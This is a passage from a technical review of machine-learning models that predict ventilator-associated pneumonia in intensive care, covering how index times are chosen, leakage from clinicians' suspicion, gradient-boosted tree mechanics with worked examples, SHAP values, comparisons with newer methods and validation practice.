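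Of the patients without VAP, 27.5% died in the ICU, and for those who died on the ventilator, the last day of ventilation was the day of death. The comparison group therefore includes both patients who were about to come off the ventilator and patients who were dying. It leaves out the ordinary days, which make up most of a patient's time on a ventilator.

Models can recognise the end of ventilation fairly well when that is their only task. *Development and validation of a machine learning model for real-time prediction* (Zappalà, Scaravilli and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of readiness to come off the ventilator. In data from outside its training set, the model reached an AUROC of 0.85 at 24 hours, 0.80 at 48 hours and 0.79 at 72 hours. These figures are close to the Tarragona results and decline similarly with distance from the event. A large part of the 0.90 could therefore have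 come from the Tarragona models learning to recognise recovery rather than pneumonia. The comparison does not prove this, since C-reactive protein and purulent secretions carry information about infection.

The names of the three models may also overstate how much warning they give. The team cut the records into 24-hour windows going back from day zero and required a stay of 72 hours, the minimum needed to fill in the inputs. That is exactly three windows, which suggests that the "24-hour" model uses data from the last day before diagnosis, right up to the event, and the "72-hour" model uses data from the third day before it. If the windows had ended 24, 48 and 72 hours before the event, the earliest would have needed a stay of 96 hours. However, one of the team's charts marks the model's output exactly 24 hours before a diagnosis, which fits this second reading better, so it is unclear which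 is right. If the last window does run up to diagnosis, the 0.90 comes from a day when many patients were already visibly ill, and the steep fall to 0.77 one day earlier is to be expected.

Berrueta and colleagues instead attribute their good result to the quality of their data. They point out that earlier studies used billing codes or inferred the time of onset, whereas doctors in their unit recorded the diagnosis and its date, and random audits check the unit's data. Reliable dates are an advantage, but all three models used the same dates, and two of them scored no better than models elsewhere.

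The version that Berrueta and colleagues posted in March 2025 is still the latest on the preprint server, and no peer-reviewed version with differently timed controls appears to have come out. Berrueta and colleagues say that the models need prospective and external validation before anyone can judge their value in practice. They do not discuss the choice of the last ventilator day among their limitations.

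### The comparison a live tool faces

The Tarragona team built its models into a dashboard that shows each patient's risk throughout the stay. The dashboard has to score every ventilated patient before anyone knows who will come off the ventilator the next day. Some of these patients may need more oxygen and higher pressures because of a worsening lung injury or fluid in the lungs from heart failure, without having pneumonia. They resemble VAP cases most closely, but a test set made up of last days on the ventilator contains few of them.

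The software also has to score the same patient again each day. In the Boston data that Zappalà and colleagues used, VAP began about once in every 42 days of ventilation, whereas one patient in nine was a case in the Tarragona test set. A live tool therefore has many more chances to raise a false alarm for each real case, and the non-cases are harder to classify correctly.

Berrueta and colleagues show the models' predictions over the whole stay for two patients. All three models predicted correctly for the patient who developed VAP. For the other patient, the 24-hour model's output stayed low throughout, but the 48-hour and 72-hour models each wrongly predicted VAP at some point. An AUROC calculated from one index time per patient misses such mistakes unless they occur on the chosen day. Two patients are too few to show how common these mistakes are.

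*Early detection of ICU acquired infections* suggests what scores to expect from a fairer comparison, although it covers all infections acquired in intensive care. The study used a landmark model, which estimates risk at successive points in the stay for the patients still under observation. Over 32,178 days of observation, the risk of infection was 3.5% per day. The model's C-index, which is related to the AUROC and uses the same scale, ranged from 0.64 to 0.72 depending on the time point. Infections other than pneumonia may be harder to predict, so timing may not explain the whole gap between these figures and 0.90.

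The Tarragona team could measure the effect of timing, because it has complete records for every stay and already runs the models on them. It could compare each patient with VAP to patients who were still ventilated and free of VAP at the same number of hours since intubation, or it could score every day for every patient in the test set. If the AUROC stayed near 0.90, the objection would no longer apply.

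### A model that updates as the stay goes on

Zappalà and colleagues designed their model for repeated use. They used 3,523 stays from MIMIC-III, 595 of them with VAP. Half of the VAP cases began within 113.5 hours of the start of ventilation.

The model estimates how long it will be until VAP begins, rather than whether a patient will get it. It is an ensemble of XGBoost regressors, meaning a combination of several boosted-tree models that each predict a time. The estimate changes as new vital signs, ventilator readings and laboratory results arrive. Temperature, breathing rate and minute ventilation (the volume of air a patient breathes in a minute) were among the most important inputs. For comparison, the team trained two static models, one for 24 hours and one for 48 hours.

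The main measure was the concordance index (C-index), the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. The order is right if the model predicts a shorter time to VAP for the patient who develops it first. A pair is comparable only if one patient is known to have developed VAP while the other was still under observation and free of it. The following example uses four invented patients to show how pairs are counted.

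| Patient | What happened | Predicted time to VAP |
|---|---|---|
| A | VAP at hour 100 | 120 hours |
| B | VAP at hour 160 | 180 hours |
| C | Off the ventilator at hour 130, no VAP | 110 hours |
| D | Off the ventilator at hour 200, no VAP | 250 hours |

Patient A can be compared with all three others, and B with D. B and C can't be compared because C left the ventilator before hour 160, and nobody knows whether C would have developed VAP by then. Nor can C and D, since neither had VAP. The model ranks three of the four comparable pairs correctly but puts C ahead of A, so the C-index is 0.75. Unlike the AUROC, the C-index also measures how well a model tells early cases from late ones.

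The real-time model had a C-index of 0.68, meaning it ranked about two in three comparable pairs correctly. Its AUROC was 0.71 and its AUPRC was 0.36. If each stay counts once, guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.17, about half the model's. The real-time model outperformed both static models, which supports the idea that new information during the stay improves prediction.

The Boston model's AUROC of 0.71 is far below 0.90, but the model may not be worse, because the two studies differ in hospital, label, inputs and index times. It is impossible to tell how much of the gap each difference explains. The Boston result is the better estimate of how a score that updates throughout the stay would perform in a unit, because that is what the team set out to measure.

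### How much warning is there?

Zappalà and colleagues report a median lead time of 53 hours before the onset of VAP. That would be long enough to send a sample and act before the illness develops, but lead time means little without the false alarm rate. An alarm that went off for every patient at hour 48 would need no model, yet its median lead time would be longer, at 65.5 hours, because half of the cases began within 113.5 hours. Lowering the alarm threshold nearly always increases both lead time and false alarms.

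Lead time also depends on how a study dates the onset of pneumonia. *Risk Factor Assessment and Predictive Modeling for Ventilator‐Associated Pneumonia* dates onset to the first moment when the record contains all three parts of the diagnosis, usually the culture order or the X-ray report, whichever comes later. It counts lead time from the first alert above the threshold. Agard and colleagues, by contrast, date onset to the culture or the antibiotic, whichever came first.

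Suppose a patient has a fever on Saturday night, a doctor orders a culture at noon on Sunday, and the X-ray report confirms a new shadow at noon on Monday. A model gives its first alert at 6 p.m. on Sunday. That alert is 18 hours early under the rule that waits for all three parts, but six hours late under the rule of Agard and colleagues.

Measuring warning time from the first alert can also count false alarms as early warnings. If a model raises a false alarm on a Wednesday and the patient happens to develop pneumonia the following Monday, the alarm counts as five days of warning. Studies would be more informative if they reported the share of cases that had an alert within a useful period, such as the two days before anyone suspected pneumonia, and the number of false alarms per day.

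Very long lead times can apply only to some patients. According to Peltekian and Liao (2026), models trained on carefully labelled ICU data can anticipate VAP up to a week in advance. In the Italian registry, however, half of all cases occurred during the first seven days of ventilation, so those patients were not yet on a ventilator a week before onset. Performance measured a week ahead among ventilated patients therefore reflects only the late cases, and these patients may differ from the rest.

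### When the model learns from the doctors' suspicion

Even a well-chosen index time can fall after the doctors have begun to act. In the example above, a doctor ordered a culture at noon on Sunday. A model that runs on Sunday evening and uses culture orders as inputs will correctly give this patient a high risk, but the doctor who ordered the culture already suspects pneumonia. This is a form of leakage, the use of information that would not be available at the time of a real prediction or, as here, only reflects what the doctors already suspect.

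Giang and colleagues provide the clearest example. Nearly all of their patients with VAP had a sputum test, compared with fewer than half of those without VAP. The most important inputs to their best model were time on the ventilator, the presence of antibiotics, the number of sputum tests and the latest score for level of consciousness. Cutting the inputs of their hour-48 model from more than 80 to five hardly changed its performance. Two of the five were antibiotics and the number of sputum cultures, so much of the information the model used reflected decisions staff had already made.

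As a rough comparison, a rule that flagged every patient with a sputum test would have a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of 52.8%, giving an AUROC of 0.74, while the best hour-48 model reached 0.80. This comparison favors the rule, because the published counts do not separate tests before hour 48 from later ones, and a model at hour 48 could not have used a sample taken on the day of diagnosis. Still, any model with such inputs should outperform a simple rule based only on tests before the index time.

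There is a similar question about time on the ventilator. Every prediction is made 48 hours after intubation, but this input is still informative, probably because the study included patients who had already come off the ventilator and so had fewer hours on record. The model could gain accuracy by using this input to identify patients who were no longer ventilated, information that nurses already have.

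Giang and colleagues write that doctors may suspect VAP and order tests or start antibiotics before hour 48, in which case the alerts "would not necessarily lead to a significant change in care". They suggest making predictions from data collected immediately after ventilation begins, when doctors have more time to intervene.

The Tarragona models have less of this problem. Antibiotic use is an input to the 48-hour and 72-hour models but not to the 24-hour model, which has the highest score. Before day zero, 67.5% of patients with VAP were on an antibiotic compared with 55% of the others, a much smaller difference than for sputum tests in Boston. However, all three models use purulent secretions, which a nurse has to notice and enter, and can also report directly to the doctor.

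### Should a model use tests and antibiotics?

There are good reasons to keep inputs such as antibiotics and culture orders. They are already in the record at the index time, so a live tool could legitimately use them. An antibiotic also changes which bacteria survive in the airway, so it may affect the risk of pneumonia whatever the reason for giving it. A culture order can reflect findings missing from the rest of the record, such as what a doctor heard through a stethoscope. Clinical suspicion of pneumonia is often wrong, so a model that sorted suspected cases into likely and unlikely ones would be useful even though it gave no early warning. Researchers should test such a diagnostic aid only on suspected patients, because an AUROC from all ventilated patients would mostly measure how well it separates suspected from unsuspected patients.

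The argument for removing culture orders from the model's inputs is strongest when the tool is meant to give early warning. The meaning of an order also depends on local habits. In a unit that takes samples from every ventilated patient twice a week, an order doesn't indicate that anyone suspects pneumonia, and a model trained on Boston data would give it the wrong weight. Using the tool could also change what an order means. If an alarm prompts staff to order a culture and that order raises the next score, the higher score will seem to confirm the alarm even though the alarm caused it.

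The simplest check is to remove sputum tests, other cultures and antibiotics from the inputs, retrain the model and compare the two versions on the same patients. If the AUROC hardly changes, the model did not depend on those entries. A large drop is harder to interpret, because removing them may take away useful information about the patient as well as signs of the doctors' suspicion. Other inputs can also reflect suspicion, such as the number or timing of blood test results, because doctors order more tests when they are worried about a patient.

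Removing the inputs also doesn't correct badly chosen index times. Agard and colleagues used only five vital signs, with no tests or antibiotics, and reported AUPRCs of 0.94 to 0.96 for predictions 6 to 24 hours ahead. An AUPRC depends on which hours of the other patients' stays serve as the comparison and how many there are, so these results cannot be compared with the 0.36 that Zappalà and colleagues obtained unless the test examples are matched first.

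A stricter check is to score patients only before anyone has ordered a culture or started a new antibiotic for a suspected infection. Every correct alarm would then come before the first recorded sign of suspicion, and researchers could measure lead time to that sign instead of to the diagnosis. MIMIC-III includes the times of cultures and antibiotics, so they could do this with the data they already have. Giang and colleagues did not report either check. The stricter one would leave fewer cases, because some patients already have a culture order by hour 48, and the AUROC would probably fall. But it would measure whether the model can warn doctors of VAP before they suspect it.

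## How gradient-boosted trees turn patient records into a risk

After choosing the label, the index time and the permitted inputs, researchers convert the patient records into a table of numbers, which is the format gradient-boosted trees use. Each row is one patient, or one patient on one day. Each column is one input, and a final column holds the label. The algorithm then searches for combinations of inputs that separate the patients labelled as having VAP from the rest.

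### From hourly records to one row

Monitors record vital signs every few minutes, while some laboratory results arrive once a day. Most groups sort the measurements into hourly slots and then summarise them over the observation window. In *Early Prediction of Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia in ICU Patients*, Faucher, Casie Chetty and colleagues (2022) averaged the values within each hour and calculated six summaries of each vital sign and laboratory test. The table shows the same steps for six hours of an invented patient's record.

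| Measurement | Hourly values | Min. | Max. | Median | First | Last | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEEP, cm of water | 5, 5, 6, 8, 8, 10 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Temperature, °C | 37.2, –, –, –, 38.0, – | 37.2 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 37.6 |
| White cells, billion per litre | –, 13, –, –, –, – | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| C-reactive protein | none | – | – | – | – | – | – |

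The first and last values show that PEEP, the pressure between breaths, rose during the window, but most other information about timing is lost. A patient whose hourly PEEP was 5, 8, 5, 8, 6 and 10 would get the same six numbers, although staff kept turning that patient's pressure up and down.

The tables of patient data quickly grow to many columns. In *Using Explainable Machine Learning to Improve Intensive Care Unit Alarm Systems*, González-Nóvoa, Busto and colleagues (2021) turned 33 clinical variables from MIMIC-III into 129 columns to predict deaths in intensive care.

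### Adding up small trees

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the last PEEP was at least 8 cm of water. Patients with the same results go into the same group, called a leaf, and get the same score. One small tree is a crude predictor because it can produce only a few scores. Boosting starts by giving every patient the same score. It then fits a small tree to the errors, adds a fraction of that tree's scores to the running totals, and repeats these steps, often hundreds of times.

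The running total is a score s on the log-odds scale, which keeps every predicted risk between 0 and 1. A risk p has the score s = ln[p / (1 − p)], and a score converts back to a risk by p = 1 / (1 + e^−s). A risk of 0.25 means odds of one to three, so its score is ln(1/3), or −1.10.

Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, defined the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

objective = Σᵢ l(yᵢ, sᵢ) + Σₖ (γTₖ + ½λ Σⱼ wⱼ²)

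The first sum runs over the patients. For patient i, yᵢ is 1 if the label is VAP and 0 if not, sᵢ is the score, and l is the loss, which measures the prediction's error. The usual loss is −ln(p) for a patient with VAP and −ln(1 − p) for a patient without it, so a confident mistake adds much more loss than a mild one. The second sum runs over the trees and penalises complexity. Tₖ is the number of leaves in tree k, and wⱼ is the weight of leaf j, the amount it adds to the score. γ (gamma) is a fixed penalty for each leaf, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty on large leaf weights.

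When XGBoost adds a tree, it approximates the loss by a quadratic curve, which requires only two numbers for each patient. One is the slope g, which measures how fast the loss changes as the score rises, and the other is the curvature h, which measures how fast the slope itself changes. For the loss above, they are

g = p − y and h = p(1 − p)

where p is the patient's current risk. Let G and H be the sums of g and h over the patients in a leaf. Giving that leaf the weight w changes the objective by about Gw + ½(H + λ)w², plus the charge γ. This expression is smallest when

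w = −G / (H + λ)

Substituting the best weights back in gives the improvement from splitting one group of patients into a left part (L) and a right part (R):

gain = ½ [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)² / (H_L + H_R + λ)] − γ

XGBoost builds each tree one split at a time because there are far too many possible trees to try them all (XGBoost, *Introduction to Boosted Trees*). For each split, it sorts the patients by each input in turn, calculates the gain at the possible thresholds and keeps the split with the highest gain.

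### One round by hand

In an example with eight ventilated patients, two develop VAP. Every patient's starting risk is 2/8, or 0.25. Each patient with VAP has g = 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, each of the others has g = 0.25, and all eight have h = 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Three patients, including both with VAP, have a PEEP of 8 or more. With λ = 1, γ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.3, a split at that threshold gives the following results.

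| | PEEP 8 or more | PEEP below 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (with VAP) | 3 (2) | 5 (0) |
| G | −0.75 − 0.75 + 0.25 = −1.25 | 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 |
| H | 3 × 0.1875 = 0.5625 | 5 × 0.1875 = 0.9375 |
| Leaf weight, −G / (H + 1) | 0.80 | −0.645 |
| New score | −1.099 + 0.3 × 0.80 = −0.859 | −1.099 − 0.3 × 0.645 = −1.292 |
| New risk | 0.298 | 0.215 |

The gain is ½ (1.25² / 1.5625 + 1.25² / 1.9375), or 0.90. The third term of the formula is zero because the slopes of all eight patients sum to zero. A test that put one case and three non-cases on each side would have a gain of zero, so XGBoost would choose the PEEP split over it.

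The risks have moved only a little because the learning rate multiplies each leaf weight by 0.3. In the next round, the slope for each of the two cases shrinks from −0.75 to −0.70, while the slope for the third patient with high PEEP grows from 0.25 to 0.30. A second tree with the same split would raise the risk of all three to 0.34. If every later tree repeated that split, their risk would approach two thirds, the share of them who had VAP, and the risk of the other five would approach zero. The model needs a second input to distinguish the third patient from the two cases.

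### Settings that control the fit

By default, XGBoost allows up to six successive tests in a tree, which makes up to 64 leaves. The number of successive tests, called the depth, limits how many inputs can act together. A tree with one test can add to the risk score when PEEP is high, while a tree with two can add to it only when PEEP is high and the patient has a fever. LightGBM, the other common implementation, usually limits the number of leaves and keeps splitting whichever leaf offers the largest gain.

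A lower learning rate requires more trees, but too many trees start to fit chance patterns in the training set. Researchers often use early stopping to avoid this. They hold back some training patients, measure the loss on them after every round and stop adding trees when it no longer falls. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, allowed up to 1,200 trees in their ICU comparisons and stopped after 20 rounds without improvement. Patients used for early stopping should not also serve as the test set, because the number of trees was chosen to suit them.

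Another setting is the smallest H that a leaf may have. By default, XGBoost rejects any split that leaves a side with H below 1. The split in the worked example leaves H at 0.56 on one side and 0.94 on the other, so it is allowed only if the limit is set to 0.56 or lower. In a real training set where 10% of patients have VAP, h starts at 0.09 per patient, so a leaf in the first tree needs at least 12 patients. For a group whose predicted risk has reached 50%, h is 0.25 and four patients are enough.

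Because VAP is uncommon, some teams also give cases extra weight. The weight suggested in XGBoost's documentation is the number of patients without the outcome divided by the number with it, which is 6/2 = 3 in the example. XGBoost then counts each case's g and h three times. The weight of the high-PEEP leaf rises from 0.80 to 1.84, and the risk after one round rises from 0.298 to 0.37. Ashrafi and colleagues instead balanced their training data with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial cases resembling the real ones. Both approaches give the rare cases more influence on the model, but they also make the predicted risks too high unless someone corrects them afterwards.

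### When "not measured" becomes a signal

Most cells in an hourly ICU record are empty. In *SLICES*, Ill, Proios and colleagues (2026) arranged 84 measurements from the first 24 hours of each MIMIC-IV and eICU stay into an hourly grid, and only 10.7% to 15.3% of the cells held a value. Many methods need a number in every cell, but XGBoost accepts blanks. For each possible split, it calculates the gain once with all patients missing that measurement on the left and once with all of them on the right. It stores the better direction as the default branch, which future patients without that measurement follow.

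Suppose doctors measured C-reactive protein in five of the eight patients, including both who developed VAP. They saw no reason to test the other three. Two of the five had a level of at least 10 mg/dL, and one of those two had VAP.

| Split | One side | Other side | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg/dL or more, unmeasured patients placed with the high values | 5 patients, 1 with VAP | 3 patients, 1 with VAP | 0.04 |
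| 10 mg/dL or more, unmeasured patients placed with the low values | 2 patients, 1 with VAP | 6 patients, 1 with VAP | 0.15 |
| Measured or not measured | 5 patients, 2 with VAP | 3 patients, none with VAP | 0.33 |

XGBoost can make the split in the bottom row by choosing a threshold below every recorded value, which sends all patients with a result one way and those with a blank the other. In this example, whether anyone ordered the test is more useful for prediction than the result. The pattern is real in these patients, but it depends on doctors' decisions about whom to test.

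Whether a value is missing therefore depends on local practice, as culture orders do. Every patient would follow the low-risk branch in a unit that never measures C-reactive protein, but hardly any would in a unit that measures it every morning.

Some teams deliberately add information about how often or how recently each variable was measured. Ill and colleagues gave their XGBoost models the number of measurements and the share of hours with a value. The LightGBM model in *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026), a study of forecasting ICU measurements, used the number of hours since the last real observation. The study gives this as one reason the trees did comparatively well on variables that staff seldom record.

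Faucher and colleagues instead replaced each missing value with the median. All the filled-in patients then share exactly the same value, so two splits, one just above it and one just below, can separate most of them from the other patients. A tree model can therefore still use missingness to make predictions after imputation.

The team also tested the effect of missing data by deleting 25%, 50% or 75% of the clinical measurements at random. The AUROC of one of their models stayed between 0.889 and 0.893, and they concluded that the model should perform well in a variety of ICUs and perhaps in less intensive settings. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because staff don't skip tests at random. Random deletion removes a similar share of measurements from patients who worry staff and patients who don't, whereas a new hospital may test different patients for different reasons. The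 team also didn't delete time on the ventilator, which was one of the model's most important inputs. A more relevant experiment would delete measurements according to another hospital's testing schedule.

### Why a few hundred cases are easy to memorise

Boosted trees can fit a small training set almost perfectly, even when some of the inputs are meaningless. In the worked example, one patient without VAP shares a leaf with the two cases. Suppose the table also contains a column of random numbers. A single threshold separates that patient from both cases if the patient has the highest or lowest of the three numbers, which happens two times in three. With ten random columns, the chance that none of them separates the patient from the cases is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000.

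Separating hundreds of cases takes more splits, but plenty are available. A model with 500 trees of 64 leaves has 32,000 leaf weights, while the VAP studies that use MIMIC-III have between 212 and 595 cases. The leaf weights do not vary independently, and the penalty, the small learning rate and the minimum leaf size all slow the separation, but they do not prevent it if training continues for long enough. As the worked example showed, repeated rounds can move a leaf's risk all the way to the share of cases in it, even though λ shrinks every step.

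Gradient-boosted trees can perform better on the patients they were trained on than on new patients, as a study of another lung disease shows. In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.999 on its training patients, but 0.890 on held-back patients from the same source, 0.846 on later patients and 0.912 on patients from elsewhere.

### What SHAP values explain

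A doctor cannot read through hundreds of trees, so researchers often summarise them with SHAP values (Shapley additive explanations). The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For one patient, it divides the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction among the inputs:

f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the prediction for the patient, E[f(X)] is the average prediction over a reference group, M is the number of inputs, and φⱼ is the SHAP value of input j.

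Suppose a model has two inputs, PEEP and temperature, and an average predicted risk of 10%. It predicts 30% for a patient with high PEEP and a fever. If only the PEEP were known, the expected prediction would be 18%, and if only the temperature were known, it would be 14%. Each input's contribution depends on which one is added first, so SHAP averages the contributions over both orders.

| Order | Added by PEEP | Added by temperature |
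|---|---|---|
| PEEP first | 18 − 10 = 8 points | 30 − 18 = 12 points |
| Temperature first | 30 − 14 = 16 points | 14 − 10 = 4 points |
| Average (SHAP value) | 12 points | 8 points |

The two values add up to the 20-point difference between the average risk and this patient's risk. For boosted trees, the software usually calculates the values in log-odds, but they add up in the same way.

A SHAP value of 12 points for PEEP means that the patient's PEEP setting added 12 points to the model's predicted risk, not that high PEEP caused 12 points of pneumonia risk. Staff raise PEEP when a patient's lungs are already failing. Turning it down would lower the predicted risk immediately, but it would not cure an infection and could harm the patient.

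An important input can be a consequence of the disease. Ashrafi and colleagues selected length of stay in the ICU and in the hospital as two of the main predictors for their XGBoost model, which reached an AUROC of 0.94 in patients with brain injury. Pneumonia lengthens both stays, and nobody knows either length until the patient leaves. *Predicting nosocomial pneumonia of patients with acute brain injury* describes an XGBoost model built from 280 patients, with an AUROC of 0.956. Its five inputs include the duration of antibiotic use and of mechanical ventilation. If the team counted days after the pneumonia began, these two inputs partly reflected treatment of the pneumonia that the model was supposed to predict.

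SHAP can show where an input starts to raise a model's prediction of death, but not whether the input harms the patient. González-Nóvoa and colleagues nevertheless described such points as "the threshold values at which a variable becomes harmful to the patient's life" and proposed setting ICU alarms at them. A low consciousness score, for example, may reflect brain damage or deliberate sedation, which call for different responses. The ICU study *Association between dynamic digital radiography findings and post-extubation respiratory deterioration* is more careful, warning that its SHAP results are not evidence of an independent statistical association.

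Explanations also vary between models that predict about equally well. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, compared the 20 most important inputs of several models for a heart disease. TabPFN, a neural network, typically shared only seven to ten of its top 20 with each conventional model, although overall performance was similar. When several inputs carry nearly the same information, different models can rely on different ones.

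SHAP is still useful for checking a model. If length of stay or an antibiotic course is near the top of SHAP's feature ranking, that is a good reason to suspect leakage.

### Does boosting earn its complexity for VAP?

Few studies of VAP compare boosted trees directly with simpler methods. Giang and colleagues tried five methods, and Agard and colleagues compared XGBoost with their neural network, PREDICT. Faucher and colleagues asked most directly whether a model that doctors can inspect would do as well.

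The study used MIMIC-III to predict, at 12, 24, 36 and 48 hours after intubation, whether the billing code for VAP would appear in a patient's record. It held back 20% of the patients for testing and compared XGBoost with an elastic-net logistic regression, which adds up straight-line effects on the log-odds scale, and an explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM also uses boosting, but it builds a separate curve for each input and allows interactions only between pairs of inputs. Readers can plot the curves to see exactly how the model converts a white cell count into a change in risk.

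The EBM reached an AUROC of 0.894 at 24 hours and 0.915 at 48 hours. It was slightly better than XGBoost at 12, 24 and 36 hours and marginally worse at 48 hours. Logistic regression was worse than the EBM at every time point. A reduced EBM that used only the first white cell count, the hours of ventilation and the last consciousness score still reached 0.893 at 24 hours. The complicated interactions that XGBoost can represent therefore seem to have added little.

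The small differences between the EBM and XGBoost may be due to chance. The data for hour 48 included 470 cases, so the test set had about 94. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.915 would then be about ±0.04. The interval for the difference between two models tested on the same patients would be narrower, but the paper does not report one. It is also unclear whether boosting was needed or whether a logistic regression with curved terms would have done as well. The team found strongly curved relationships between the main inputs and VAP, but compared the boosted models only with a logistic regression that lacked such terms.

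Faucher and colleagues also say their model improved on the earlier one by Giang and colleagues, whose best AUROC at hour 48 was 0.80. Most of that improvement may come from the choice of patients. Both studies used the same database and the same code, and had similar numbers of cases (524 for Giang and 470 for Faucher), but the number of patients without the code rose from 5,602 to 18,671. Many of the extra patients may have come off the ventilator within hours, because Faucher and colleagues required the record, not the ventilation, to continue up to the index time. Time on the ventilator, one of the three most important inputs, would easily identify these patients.

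A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose the new model did no better than the old one on the original 5,602 patients without the code, correctly ranking 80% of their pairings with VAP cases. Its overall AUROC would still reach 0.915 if it correctly ranked 96% of the pairings between VAP cases and the additional 13,069 patients. That is plausible if most of the additional patients were breathing on their own by the index time. The team could check by testing the model only on patients who were still ventilated then.

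### Newer rivals on intensive care data

In recent comparisons on other ICU outcomes, no method was best overall. Ill and colleagues gave several methods the first 24 hours of data from the same patients. The table shows the AUPRC on MIMIC-IV for XGBoost, GRU-D (a neural network that processes the record hour by hour) and the best of several transformers (the type of neural network used in language models).

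| Outcome | XGBoost | GRU-D | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the following 24 hours | 0.402 | 0.480 | 0.456 |
| Death in hospital | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.579 |
| Acute kidney injury in the following 24 hours | 0.729 | 0.661 | 0.693 |

The order was similar in eICU. The form of the input may explain part of the pattern. The study defined kidney injury as a rise in creatinine, a blood measurement, above its lowest value on the first day, and XGBoost's table already has a column for that lowest value. Predicting imminent death may depend more on how the patient's condition is changing, which summaries record poorly. VAP could resemble either outcome, since a rise in temperature and oxygen needs over two days is a trend, but a few well-chosen columns can capture it.

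*Which Model, For Which Variable?* found that LightGBM had the lowest validation error of any single model for forecasting individual measurements on all five ICU databases. It beat the strongest neural network from the original comparison by 1.7% to 11.1%. A method that combined several models for each variable did better still, by 2.9% to 5.9%, although the difference on one database could have been due to chance.

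Tabular foundation models are a more recent alternative to gradient-boosted trees. Developers train these large neural networks in advance, mostly on simulated tables. The network then takes a new table of patients with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of others without further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* presents the second version of one such model, TabPFN, and reports that it beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Most of the VAP datasets are about that size, including the one from Tarragona with 2,714 patients.

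The advantage has been less consistent on clinical data. Shaktah and colleagues tested TabPFN on 12 tasks, none of them from intensive care. It beat the best conventional model on two and lost on ten, but most differences in AUROC were within 0.02. The comparison favours the conventional models, because the team picked the best of 12 for each task after seeing the results. TabPFN also took about five and a half times as long to run.

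Cannistraci and Vogt compared tuned XGBoost with eight foundation models for predicting death in intensive care. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.819 on MIMIC-III and 0.792 on eICU, while the best foundation model reached 0.811 and 0.771. However, the foundation models received at most 3,000 patients as examples, compared with about 18,000 or more for XGBoost. In the same study, several foundation models ranked above tuned boosted trees across a large collection of mostly non-medical datasets, even with half of their layers removed.

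Other results are equally mixed. In *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability*, Brima and Atemkeng (2025) found that XGBoost performed best on eICU, while foundation models performed best on emergency department records from Boston. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, a study of acute kidney injury, TabPFN performed slightly better than the tree models. In the asthma study, TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost on held-back patients (0.964 vs 0.890) but lower on patients from elsewhere (0.858 vs 0.912).

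Boosted trees are a reasonable choice for VAP because they run quickly on ordinary computers and need little data preparation, but the evidence does not show that they are the best choice. Good methods mostly differ by a few hundredths of AUROC, whereas Giang's and Faucher's results differ by more than a tenth. A hospital choosing between two published models should therefore look at which patients each study included before it looks at the algorithm.

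Newer algorithms still need enough patients to train on. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients whose true risks were known and compared three foundation models with a form of logistic regression designed for rare outcomes. When 3% of patients had the outcome, close to the 2.5% in Faucher's data, even training sets of 3,000 patients produced well-calibrated risks only 35% to 50% of the time with logistic regression or the two better foundation models. The third foundation model did far worse.

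## What performance on training and test sets shows

A boosted-tree model can memorise a few hundred cases of VAP, so its accuracy on the patients it was trained on is a poor guide to its accuracy on new patients. Researchers therefore keep some patients out of the training set and measure the AUROC on them. This estimate is unbiased only if those patients had no influence on the model, and it is imprecise if too few of them had VAP.

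### Random splits and cross-validation

A random split assigns patients to a training set or a test set by chance, usually in a ratio of 80 to 20 or 70 to 30. The team fits the model on the training set and measures its performance once on the test set. The team also has to choose settings such as the number and depth of the trees. If it chose them by their test scores, the test patients would have helped to shape the model.

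Cross-validation within the training set avoids this problem. Giang and colleagues held back a fifth of their 6,126 ventilated patients as a test set and divided the rest into four parts. For each combination of settings, they trained a model on three parts, measured its AUROC on the fourth, and repeated this until they had used each part once for measurement. They kept the settings with the best score and used the test set only at the end. They also filled in missing values with medians from only the training patients.

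Liang and colleagues tested their model by cross-validation. They divided 10,431 patients into five parts and tested on each part in turn, so all 212 cases counted towards the result instead of about 42. They chose the settings by a second round of cross-validation within the other four parts. Their method was a random forest, which averages many trees grown independently, and most of its 42 inputs described the patient's first day. Because VAP was rare, they divided the patients without it into 100 groups, trained a separate forest on each group together with the cases, and combined the 100 forests. The AUROC was 0.84, with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 71%.

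This is one of the sounder designs among the VAP studies. The team filled in missing values with medians from the whole cohort, including test patients, but leaving out a fifth of the 10,431 patients would barely change those medians. The "± 2%" beside the AUROC is a standard deviation between subsets of the data, not a confidence interval. The team did not publish a training score.

### The gap between training and test scores

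Statisticians call the drop from the training score to the test score "optimism", and a large drop is a sign of overfitting. Ashrafi and colleagues published both scores for six methods, which they trained on 585 brain-injured patients and tested on 251.

| Method | Training AUROC | Test AUROC | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.117 |
| Neural network | 0.980 | 0.896 | 0.084 |
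| AdaBoost (an older boosting method) | 0.974 | 0.918 | 0.056 |
| XGBoost | 0.988 | 0.940 | 0.048 |
| Logistic regression | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.022 |
| Random forest | 0.946 | 0.925 | 0.021 |

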